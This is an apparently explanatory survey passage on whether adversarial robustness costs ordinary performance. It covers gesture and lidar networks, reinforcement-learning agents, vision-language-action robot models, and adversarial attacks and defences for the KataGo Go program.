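At a budget of 2, the ResNet-50 lost less than one point of standard accuracy on the validation images and gained about 81 points of robust accuracy. On photographs from the new place, the same network lost 17.5 points. Testing only on the validation images would have suggested that there was almost no trade-off.

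The largest transformer was 3.7 points more accurate on the new photographs after robust training at a budget of 2, although its accuracy varied by about three points between repetitions. It was still less accurate than the best ordinary network, a ViT-Small with 94.1%. As on CIFAR-10, the measured loss of accuracy depends on which ordinary network is used for comparison.

Convolutional networks larger than the ResNet-50 did worse. At a budget of 8, the ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 averaged about 44% on the validation images and 42% on the new ones, almost exactly the shares of images in those collections that show no gesture. They had apparently learned to answer "idle" every time. Mądry and colleagues' small networks also gave the same answer to every image, but the likely cause here is the training procedure rather than a lack of capacity, because the smaller ResNet-50 did not fail this way.

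The final version of the study supports this reading. It adds adversarial weight perturbation, which disturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs during training. With this method and a budget of 8, the ViT-Large reached 89.7% robust accuracy and 88.9% test accuracy, compared with 47.2% test accuracy in the earlier experiment. Its test accuracy was still 5.2 points below that of the best ordinary network. Robust accuracy can be higher than test accuracy here only because the two were measured on different photographs.

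The third task used the lidar network with its safety rule. Making the network 16 times larger raised its validation accuracy at level 1 from 75.1% to 78.7%. The ordinary network also improved, from 83.2% to 85.2%, so the gap shrank only from 8.1 to 6.5 points. At level 3, the larger network gained 2.1 points and remained more than 30 points behind. None of the networks with a safety guarantee reached 80%, the accuracy that had seemed necessary in earlier tests on the robot.

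Lechner and colleagues conclude that the harm from adversarial training still outweighs the improvements "by an order of magnitude". That is fair for the strictest lidar rule and for driving in autumn, but too pessimistic for gesture recognition with the better training method and for driving in familiar conditions, where the transformer had 9 crashes and the small convolutional network had 63. Network size and training procedure explain a good part of the loss on familiar inputs, but much less of the loss in places and seasons missing from the training data.

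### Measuring the robustness of reinforcement-learning agents

Reinforcement-learning agents generate their own training data. Most experiments on their robustness use Atari games, which the agent plays using the screen image as input, or MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which simple robots learn to walk or swim.

An agent's robust return is even harder to measure than a classifier's robust accuracy, because an attacker can plan many steps ahead. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) describes early defences that trained a policy to keep its actions steady when its observations changed slightly. These defences were too weak against stronger attacks. Later methods alternate between training the agent and training a second agent to attack it, but this is difficult with inputs as large as an Atari screen.

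Each learned attacker has to train against one particular agent, and some learn badly. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore uses 2,328 attackers for each combination of defence and MuJoCo task. It cites 30, 50 and 216 as typical numbers in earlier work. As with classifiers, weak attackers inflate measured robustness, so older results may understate how much performance an agent loses for a given level of robustness.

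Reinforcement learning can also give a false appearance of robustness. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct label. On CIFAR-10, a small network's accuracy under PGD rose from 5% to 56%, while its standard accuracy fell by only two or three points. But the new networks still misclassified adversarial examples made on ordinary networks, so the result does not show an escape from the trade-off. Reinforcement learning had made the gradients small and erratic, so PGD could no longer find the harmful changes, though they still existed. The experiment tested only classifiers, but a test that relies on gradients could overstate a game-playing agent's robustness in the same way.

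### Fragile directions that agents share

Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, looked for non-robust features in Atari agents. She computed a perturbation from one randomly chosen screen and added the same pattern to every screen of another episode. She measured the harm as the share of its score that the agent lost, on a scale where 100% means doing as badly as an agent that always picks the worst action.

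A single sparse perturbation pattern reduced ordinary agents' scores by between 52% and 100% in six games. Random noise of the same Euclidean length reduced them by less than 8%. Patterns from a different game lowered scores by between 31% and 99%.

She then tested agents trained with Zhang, Chen and colleagues' penalty for changing behaviour under attack. The patterns came from ordinary agents.

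| Game | Random noise | Pattern from the same game | Pattern from another game |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner | 2% | 40% | 55% |
| Pong | 2% | 100% | 66% |
| BankHeist | 6% | 76% | 24% |

The robust agents were still sensitive to directions that also harm ordinary agents. Korkmaz takes this as evidence that both kinds of agent rely on the same non-robust features, which come from the games themselves. If she is right, robust training did not remove these features, so their removal can't explain any natural return that the robust agents lost.

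The experiment does not rule out other explanations. Korkmaz chose the size of the patterns so that random noise of that size would be harmless, not to match the limit on changes used in robust training. The robust agents may therefore have faced larger changes than they had trained for.

The results also don't show that the patterns are useful, whereas Ilyas and colleagues' fixed-label experiment did show this for photographs. Korkmaz's evidence is that the patterns often push an agent towards one action. In CrazyClimber, 71% of the changed moves went to the same action, and in JamesBond the favoured action stopped the agent from jumping far enough over obstacles. Either a useful feature or a quirk of the network could cause this. The transfer between games is even some evidence against useful features, because there is no obvious reason why a pattern that indicates the best move in one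 game would do so in another. The patterns may transfer because the agents have similar architectures.

### Robust agents and natural changes

Making an agent more robust to one kind of change may make it less robust to another. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) tested Atari agents on screens altered in ways that did not target the particular agent, such as blur, compression, small rotations and shifts of one or two pixels. She tested ordinary agents, those of Zhang, Chen and colleagues, and agents trained with RADIAL, a method that uses guaranteed bounds on the agent's value estimates. The table gives the share of the score that each agent lost.

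| Change to the screen | BankHeist: ordinary | BankHeist: Zhang et al. | BankHeist: RADIAL | Pong: ordinary | Pong: Zhang et al. | Pong: RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 97% | 88% | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Compression | 98% | 96% | 100% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Blur | 98% | 0% | 99% | 100% | 81% | 90% |
| Rotation | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Shift | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

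Nearly every agent failed completely under these changes, so the table is a poor test of which training method is better. The clearest difference favours robust training, since blur did not harm one of the robust agents in BankHeist.

Korkmaz's claim that robust agents are more fragile is based on a further experiment that varied the strength of each change. Over a wide range of brightness shifts, the robust agent's score collapsed while the ordinary agent's hardly changed. She attributes this to spatial frequency. Adversarial perturbations consist mostly of fine detail, so training against them makes an agent ignore it and depend more on coarse properties of the screen, such as overall brightness. The blur result also fits this explanation, because blur removes fine detail that the robust agent may not have been using.

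The same mechanism could explain the autumn crashes. A driving network that has stopped using fine texture has to find the road by large areas of light and colour, which change with the season. This is a guess, since Lechner and colleagues didn't examine which features their networks used. If it is right, giving up fragile features reduces performance only slightly in familiar conditions, but greatly when the remaining features change.

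### When an adversary improves the agent

Pinto and colleagues found the opposite with their adversary, which pushes a simulated robot while it learns to move. The adversary pulls at a hopping robot's foot, for example, or at the torso and both feet of a running cheetah. The robot and the adversary take turns learning, each with its policy fixed while the other improves.

They trained 50 policies per task with different random seeds and compared them with 50 from ordinary training. The table shows the average natural return of the best policy of each kind.

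| Task | Ordinary training | Training against forces | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.0% |
| HalfCheetah | 5,093 | 5,444 | +6.9% |
| Swimmer | 358 | 354 | −1.1% |
| Hopper | 3,614 | 3,590 | −0.7% |
| Walker2d | 5,418 | 5,854 | +8.0% |

The best robust policies did clearly better on two tasks and very slightly worse on two others. On average over all 50 seeds, training against forces gave a higher natural return on all four harder tasks. The resulting policies also performed better when Pinto and colleagues changed the robot's mass or the floor's friction.

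No policy can outperform the optimal one when there is no attacker, so ordinary training must have fallen short of the optimum on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. Pinto and colleagues note that only a small fraction of ordinary training runs produce a stable walk on tasks such as Walker2d. Practice recovering from the adversary's pushes seems to help the robot find a better gait, much as adversarial training helped image classifiers when there were few training images.

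Part of the gain may come from extra simulation. Both methods ran for the same number of iterations, but each iteration of the adversarial method also included runs to train the adversary. The results also don't show how a fully trained ordinary agent would compare.

The difference in attackers helps explain the contrast with the Atari agents. A push changes what happens to the robot but leaves its observations accurate, so the robot can keep using all of them, including weak signals. An agent that expects false observations has to discount some of them, and it loses any information they carried.

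### More samples or more situations

A simulator can generate as many samples as computing power allows. If robust agents lost natural return only because they had too few samples, longer training would recover it. However, taking more samples from the same road does not add new seasons to the data. The driving networks trained for 900,000 steps, but only on recordings from summer and winter.

Xie and Zhang (2025), in *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula that separates the two. Let M be the probability that a randomly chosen environment is one of those the agent trained in. Then

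$$\text{return over all environments} \;\ge\; \text{return over training environments} - \frac{2\,r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,(1-M)$$

where r_max is the largest reward or penalty in a step and γ is the discount factor. With r_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, returns lie between −100 and 100. An agent that has trained in 90% of environments can lose up to 20 points on average over all of them. Longer training can raise the first term on the right, but only new environments reduce the second.

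The formula treats every new environment as the worst case, so it greatly overstates the loss when new environments resemble old ones. If a game can generate endless levels and the agent has trained on a few hundred, M is close to zero and the guarantee is useless. Agents can still do well on new levels, as long as they have learned to ignore irrelevant details such as the background.

Xie and Zhang encourage this by training two agents together. Each agent learns to keep its own decisions stable despite differences between the two agents' internal representations, and to make those differences as disruptive as possible for the other agent. They report that this considerably improved performance on levels not used in training in Procgen, a collection of games with computer-generated levels. Like Pinto and colleagues' forces, the adversary improved performance without an attack.

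The gesture and driving results suggest that the training data lacked variety more than quantity, because robust training did the most harm in new places and seasons. Photographs from other rooms might have fixed the gesture network, but more photographs from the original room probably would not have. The studies above didn't vary the number of samples and the number of environments separately, so it is still unknown how much natural return increasing each would recover.

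### Vision-language-action models

The newest robot controllers are vision-language-action models, large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output the robot's movements. They learn from far more varied data than Lechner and colleagues' networks did, but are still fragile. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tests such models on simulated tasks with disturbances to their images, instructions, actions and surroundings. The disturbances reduced the models' success rates from between 79% and 97% to between 40% and 63%. Covering part of the camera's view did the most damage, reducing success to a third of its original rate on average. Delaying the robot's actions reduced it to just under half.

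Success in normal conditions did not reliably predict success under disturbance. AVA-VLA succeeded in 95% of normal attempts and 50% of disturbed ones, while CogACT succeeded in 94% and 58%. This difference between the models isn't evidence of a trade-off, because they differ in many ways besides their robustness.

Vision-language-action models are also vulnerable to ordinary adversarial examples. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) attacked OpenVLA-7B using ten steps of PGD at 8/255. The model's success rate fell by 20 percentage points both at closing a drawer and at moving one object near another, and by 45 points at opening a drawer. At picking up a can, where the model normally succeeded only 10% of the time, the attack raised its success rate by 33 points. The attack pushes a model away from the action it would otherwise take, which can help if that action was wrong. A small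 drop under attack can therefore mean that a policy already performed poorly without the attack.

*RobustVLA* (2025) applies adversarial training to these models. It adds two terms to the usual loss for imitating recorded actions, one to keep the output steady when the input changes and one to handle worst-case changes to the output, which are found with PGD. With OpenVLA as the base model, the success rate rose from 11.8% to 24.9% under a constant bias in the robot's actions and from 49.3% to 64.5% with adversarial instructions. Under Gaussian noise in the actions, it rose only from 7.4% to 10.1%. Measuring the trade-off would also require both models' success rates on undisturbed tasks.

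Becoming robust to some changes can make a robot ignore information it needs. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) concerns vision-language-action models that became robust to changes in lighting but could no longer distinguish colours. Colour is a non-robust feature when the lighting can change, because a red lamp can make a white cup look red. But a robot that ignores colour can't obey an instruction to pick up the red cup. More training would help only if the robot learned to judge the lighting from the rest of the scene and correct for it, as people do.

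## Experiments on Go programs

Robots and Atari agents often perform poorly even without an attacker, so it can be hard to tell a lack of robustness from a lack of skill. Programs that play the board game Go don't have this problem. KataGo, a leading open-source program, learns by playing against itself, and its current training run had produced more than 106 million games by late 2026, according to its website. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026, but with a two-stone head start. Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* reports that Shin had said before the match that people can't beat AI in an even game.

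An attacker in Go can only make legal moves, so researchers don't have to choose a perturbation budget. If Tseng and colleagues are right that Go has no fundamental trade-off, any loss of strength from robust training must be due to the program's data, network or training method.

### Beating KataGo without playing well

In Go, players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 × 19 points. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo's network takes in a position and outputs promising moves and a probability of winning, and a search then explores possible continuations. More search, measured in "visits" per move, makes KataGo stronger, and recent networks surpass the best humans with only 64 visits.

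Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained attacking programs specifically to beat KataGo. Each program plays against a fixed copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves. It can query KataGo's network while planning but can't read the weights.

Their first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game. The researchers blocked this attack with a rule about when KataGo may pass, then trained a second attacker against the patched program.

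The second attacker lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo could prevent this by capturing the small group first. But its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops sharply only one move before KataGo loses the ring.

This "cyclic" attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer, the attack still won 72% of 50 games. Yet human amateurs beat the attacker. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the game records and used it without computer help to beat a leading KataGo bot in more than 90% of games.

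Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Wang and colleagues also cite a separate team whose attacker won 65% of games against a copy of AlphaZero, DeepMind's Go program, at 800 visits.

### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written cyclic positions, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The resulting networks beat the original attacker almost every time. But when Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits.

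Tseng and colleagues attacked two later networks from the same training run and tried two other defences. In the first, they alternately trained KataGo against the latest attacker and the attacker against the latest KataGo, for nine rounds. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself. In the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

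| Defending network | Attack | Attacker's win rate | With more search | Attacker's compute as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, undefended | Cyclic | 97% at 4,096 visits | 72% at 10 million | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023, seeded positions | Cyclic | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023, seeded positions | "Gift" | 91% at 512 | – | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024, seeded positions | Cyclic | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
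| Nine rounds | Cyclic, from the last round | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, new attacker | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, another new attacker | 91% at 512 | 5% at 4,096 | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | – | 78% at 65,536 | 467% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. After KataGo's developers added positions from both December attackers to its training, the cyclic attacker's win rate fell from 65% to 3% and the gift attacker's from 91% to 0%. But Tseng and colleagues then adapted an older cyclic attacker to the May 2024 network, using only 293 GPU-days (days of computing on one V100 graphics card).

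More search helped the nine-round network much more against some attackers than against others. The two new attackers almost always lost once the network used 4,096 visits. Those losses don't show that the network is safe at that level, because the attacker from the last round won 42% of games even at 65,536 visits, despite having trained only against versions that used up to 512 visits.

The compute shares understate how much compute the attacks took relative to the defence, because the defender's total includes all of KataGo's ordinary training. KataGo's defensive training over the nine rounds took only 282 GPU-days. Of the two new attackers, the one that used less compute took 1,401 GPU-days, which is 5% of the defender's total but five times the defensive training. The transformer's figure overstates the attack's compute, because it includes the original attacker's training. Adapting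 that attacker to the transformer took 409 GPU-days, or 73% of the compute used to train the transformer.

### The cost in ordinary strength

Tseng and colleagues estimate in an appendix that the nine-round network is 107 Elo points weaker at 4,096 visits than the KataGo network it started from. On the Elo scale, a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of games. When the two networks played each other at that setting, the original won 66% of games.

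This loss hardly matters against people. The nine-round network has an estimated rating of 5,017, and the highest rating any human had reached at the time was 3,877. By the Elo formula, a player rated 3,877 would win about one game in 700 against the defended network and one in 1,300 against the original.

It isn't clear that robustness caused the loss. During the nine rounds, KataGo played its training games with 300 visits per move, whereas its official training run used at least 1,500 for its full searches. Tseng and colleagues also switched off several features of KataGo's usual self-play to simplify the work. Either change could have weakened the network even if it had never trained against an attacker. Separating these effects would require training the original network for equally long under the same settings, but on self-play alone.

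A preliminary experiment by Tseng and colleagues comes closer to such a comparison. They trained copies of the original network on different mixtures of self-play data and data from games against the attacker. With 80% self-play data or less, ordinary strength often fell sharply. With 95% or more, the network took longer to learn to beat the attacker. They settled on 90%, which corresponds to 82% of games because a self-play game yields twice as much data as a game against the attacker. This is a trade-off for a fixed amount of training, but it doesn't show that the loss of ordinary strength would remain after longer training or in a larger network.

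The official KataGo networks show no obvious loss of strength from the seeded positions. Their estimated rating at 64 visits rose from 3,951 in December 2023 to 3,967 in May 2024, while adversarial training continued. However, nobody trained a matching network without those positions, so KataGo's general improvement could be hiding a small loss. Even the simple rule against early passing may have weakened the program a little. The patched version won only 456 of 1,000 games against the original without search and 461 of 1,000 with 2,048 visits, though Wang and colleagues call the two about equally strong.

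The transformer was weaker than a convolutional network when both had the same computing time per move. This weakness comes from the architecture, not from training against an attacker, since the transformer learned only from self-play.

In another appendix result, the transformer and a small convolutional network lost more often to the original cyclic attacker as they became stronger during self-play. This does not establish a trade-off, because the losses measure vulnerability to one attacker rather than robust return. That attacker had learned to exploit a strong KataGo network, and may fail against weaker networks because they make different mistakes. Wang and colleagues found that an attack on a late KataGo network transferred poorly to a much earlier one, and an attack on the early network transferred poorly to later ones.

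### Missing variety in the training games

In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's article about the defences, a KataGo developer attributes the weakness to a lack of suitable data. Self-play explores ordinary fights between large groups quite well, but cyclic groups rarely arise, so the network has too few examples to learn them. This is a form of dataset insufficiency that more games of the same kind would barely reduce.

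The defence experiments support this account. Training on a small share of cyclic positions made KataGo nearly immune to any one attacker, but it had to learn to defend against each variation of the attack separately. People see these variations as minor and can defend against all of them in the same way. They also need far fewer examples, so a shortage of examples is only part of the explanation.

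Finding new attacks also takes a lot of compute. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defender. Tseng and colleagues suggest developing attacks that take less compute to find, so that KataGo can train against many more of them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one possible approach, MADRID, which searches for situations in which a game-playing agent fails and does not need to train an attacker.

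### A feature the network never learned

Tseng and colleagues say that KataGo fails to represent cyclic shapes, a feature that amateurs learn easily. They built an 11 × 11 position that contains a ring and is winning for Black, but the transformer at 512 visits gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When they changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%, which was correct.

Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activations on two positions that differed by one stone, one with a ring and one without. The activations were similar up to layer 25, but a few channels in layer 26 differed strongly. Adversarial training changed those same channels in much the same way as breaking the ring did. This suggests that the training corrected a specific misjudgement, at least for some positions, and didn't make the network discard many useful features.

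KataGo's usual way of judging whether a group is safe counts as a non-robust feature, because it works in ordinary games but not against an attacker. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, a robust classifier has no equally good replacement for its weak features. In Go, however, a program could learn to judge cyclic groups correctly without changing its correct judgements of ordinary groups, so it would not have to lose strength. A network of fixed size might still lose some strength if it had too little capacity to judge both kinds of group.

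No one knows how many such errors remain. The online discussion *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* describes two possibilities. KataGo may have one or two bugs that some adversarial training could fix, or it may have a huge number of misjudgements that new attackers can keep finding. The gift attack and the repeated success of new cyclic attacks fit the second possibility better.

### Network design

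The transformer's 78% loss rate shows that changing the architecture isn't enough, though convolutional networks may miss rings because they process the board locally. Even without further training, the original attacker won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits.

A network that mixed convolutional and transformer blocks did better in a more limited test. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained two ten-block networks on a million games between strong human players, one purely convolutional and the other with transformer blocks between the convolutional ones. The mixed network won 60.9% of its games against four KataGo networks, while the convolutional one won 53.6%. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, the mixed design also cut the cyclic attack's measured success from 70.44% to 23.91%.

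Greater strength and greater resistance to a known attack can therefore go together. But Ju and colleagues used a fixed set of games, and KataGo's defences also worked well against known attacks before new ones broke them. Their convolutional network was vulnerable even though it had learned from human games, perhaps because rings are rare in those games too, so self-play can't be the only cause of the problem.

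KataGo's main training run switched to transformer networks in August 2026, and its strongest network is now a transformer. KataGo's announcements report gains in strength and efficiency but don't mention cyclic attacks. Training a new attacker against these networks would test the architecture better than attacking Tseng and colleagues' transformer did, because that network was only about as strong as a top human.

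### The "robustness tax"

FAR.AI, the research organisation behind much of this work on Go, argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that making systems more robust generally makes them less capable. It called this loss a "robustness tax". The main evidence comes from image classifiers. DensePure, a leading certified defence in 2022, had 84% standard accuracy on ImageNet, which ordinary networks had reached four years earlier. FAR.AI inferred that the most capable systems at any time may be especially vulnerable, though it also noted that greater capability often improves robustness.

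The essay cites Tsipras and colleagues in support of a trade-off, and Tseng and colleagues cite the same paper when they say that Go has none. The two positions are compatible if the essay describes the accuracy lost with current methods and the Go paper describes what a perfect player could achieve. However, the essay's argument for a general trade-off is weaker than its wording suggests. Comparing DensePure with an older ordinary network mixes the effect of robustness with other differences, and a theorem about one artificial distribution doesn't establish a trade-off for every task.

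The essay also suggests that developers could "overshoot" on capability and then give some of it up for robustness. The nine-round KataGo network lost 107 Elo points of ordinary strength and remained far above human level, but new attackers still beat it.
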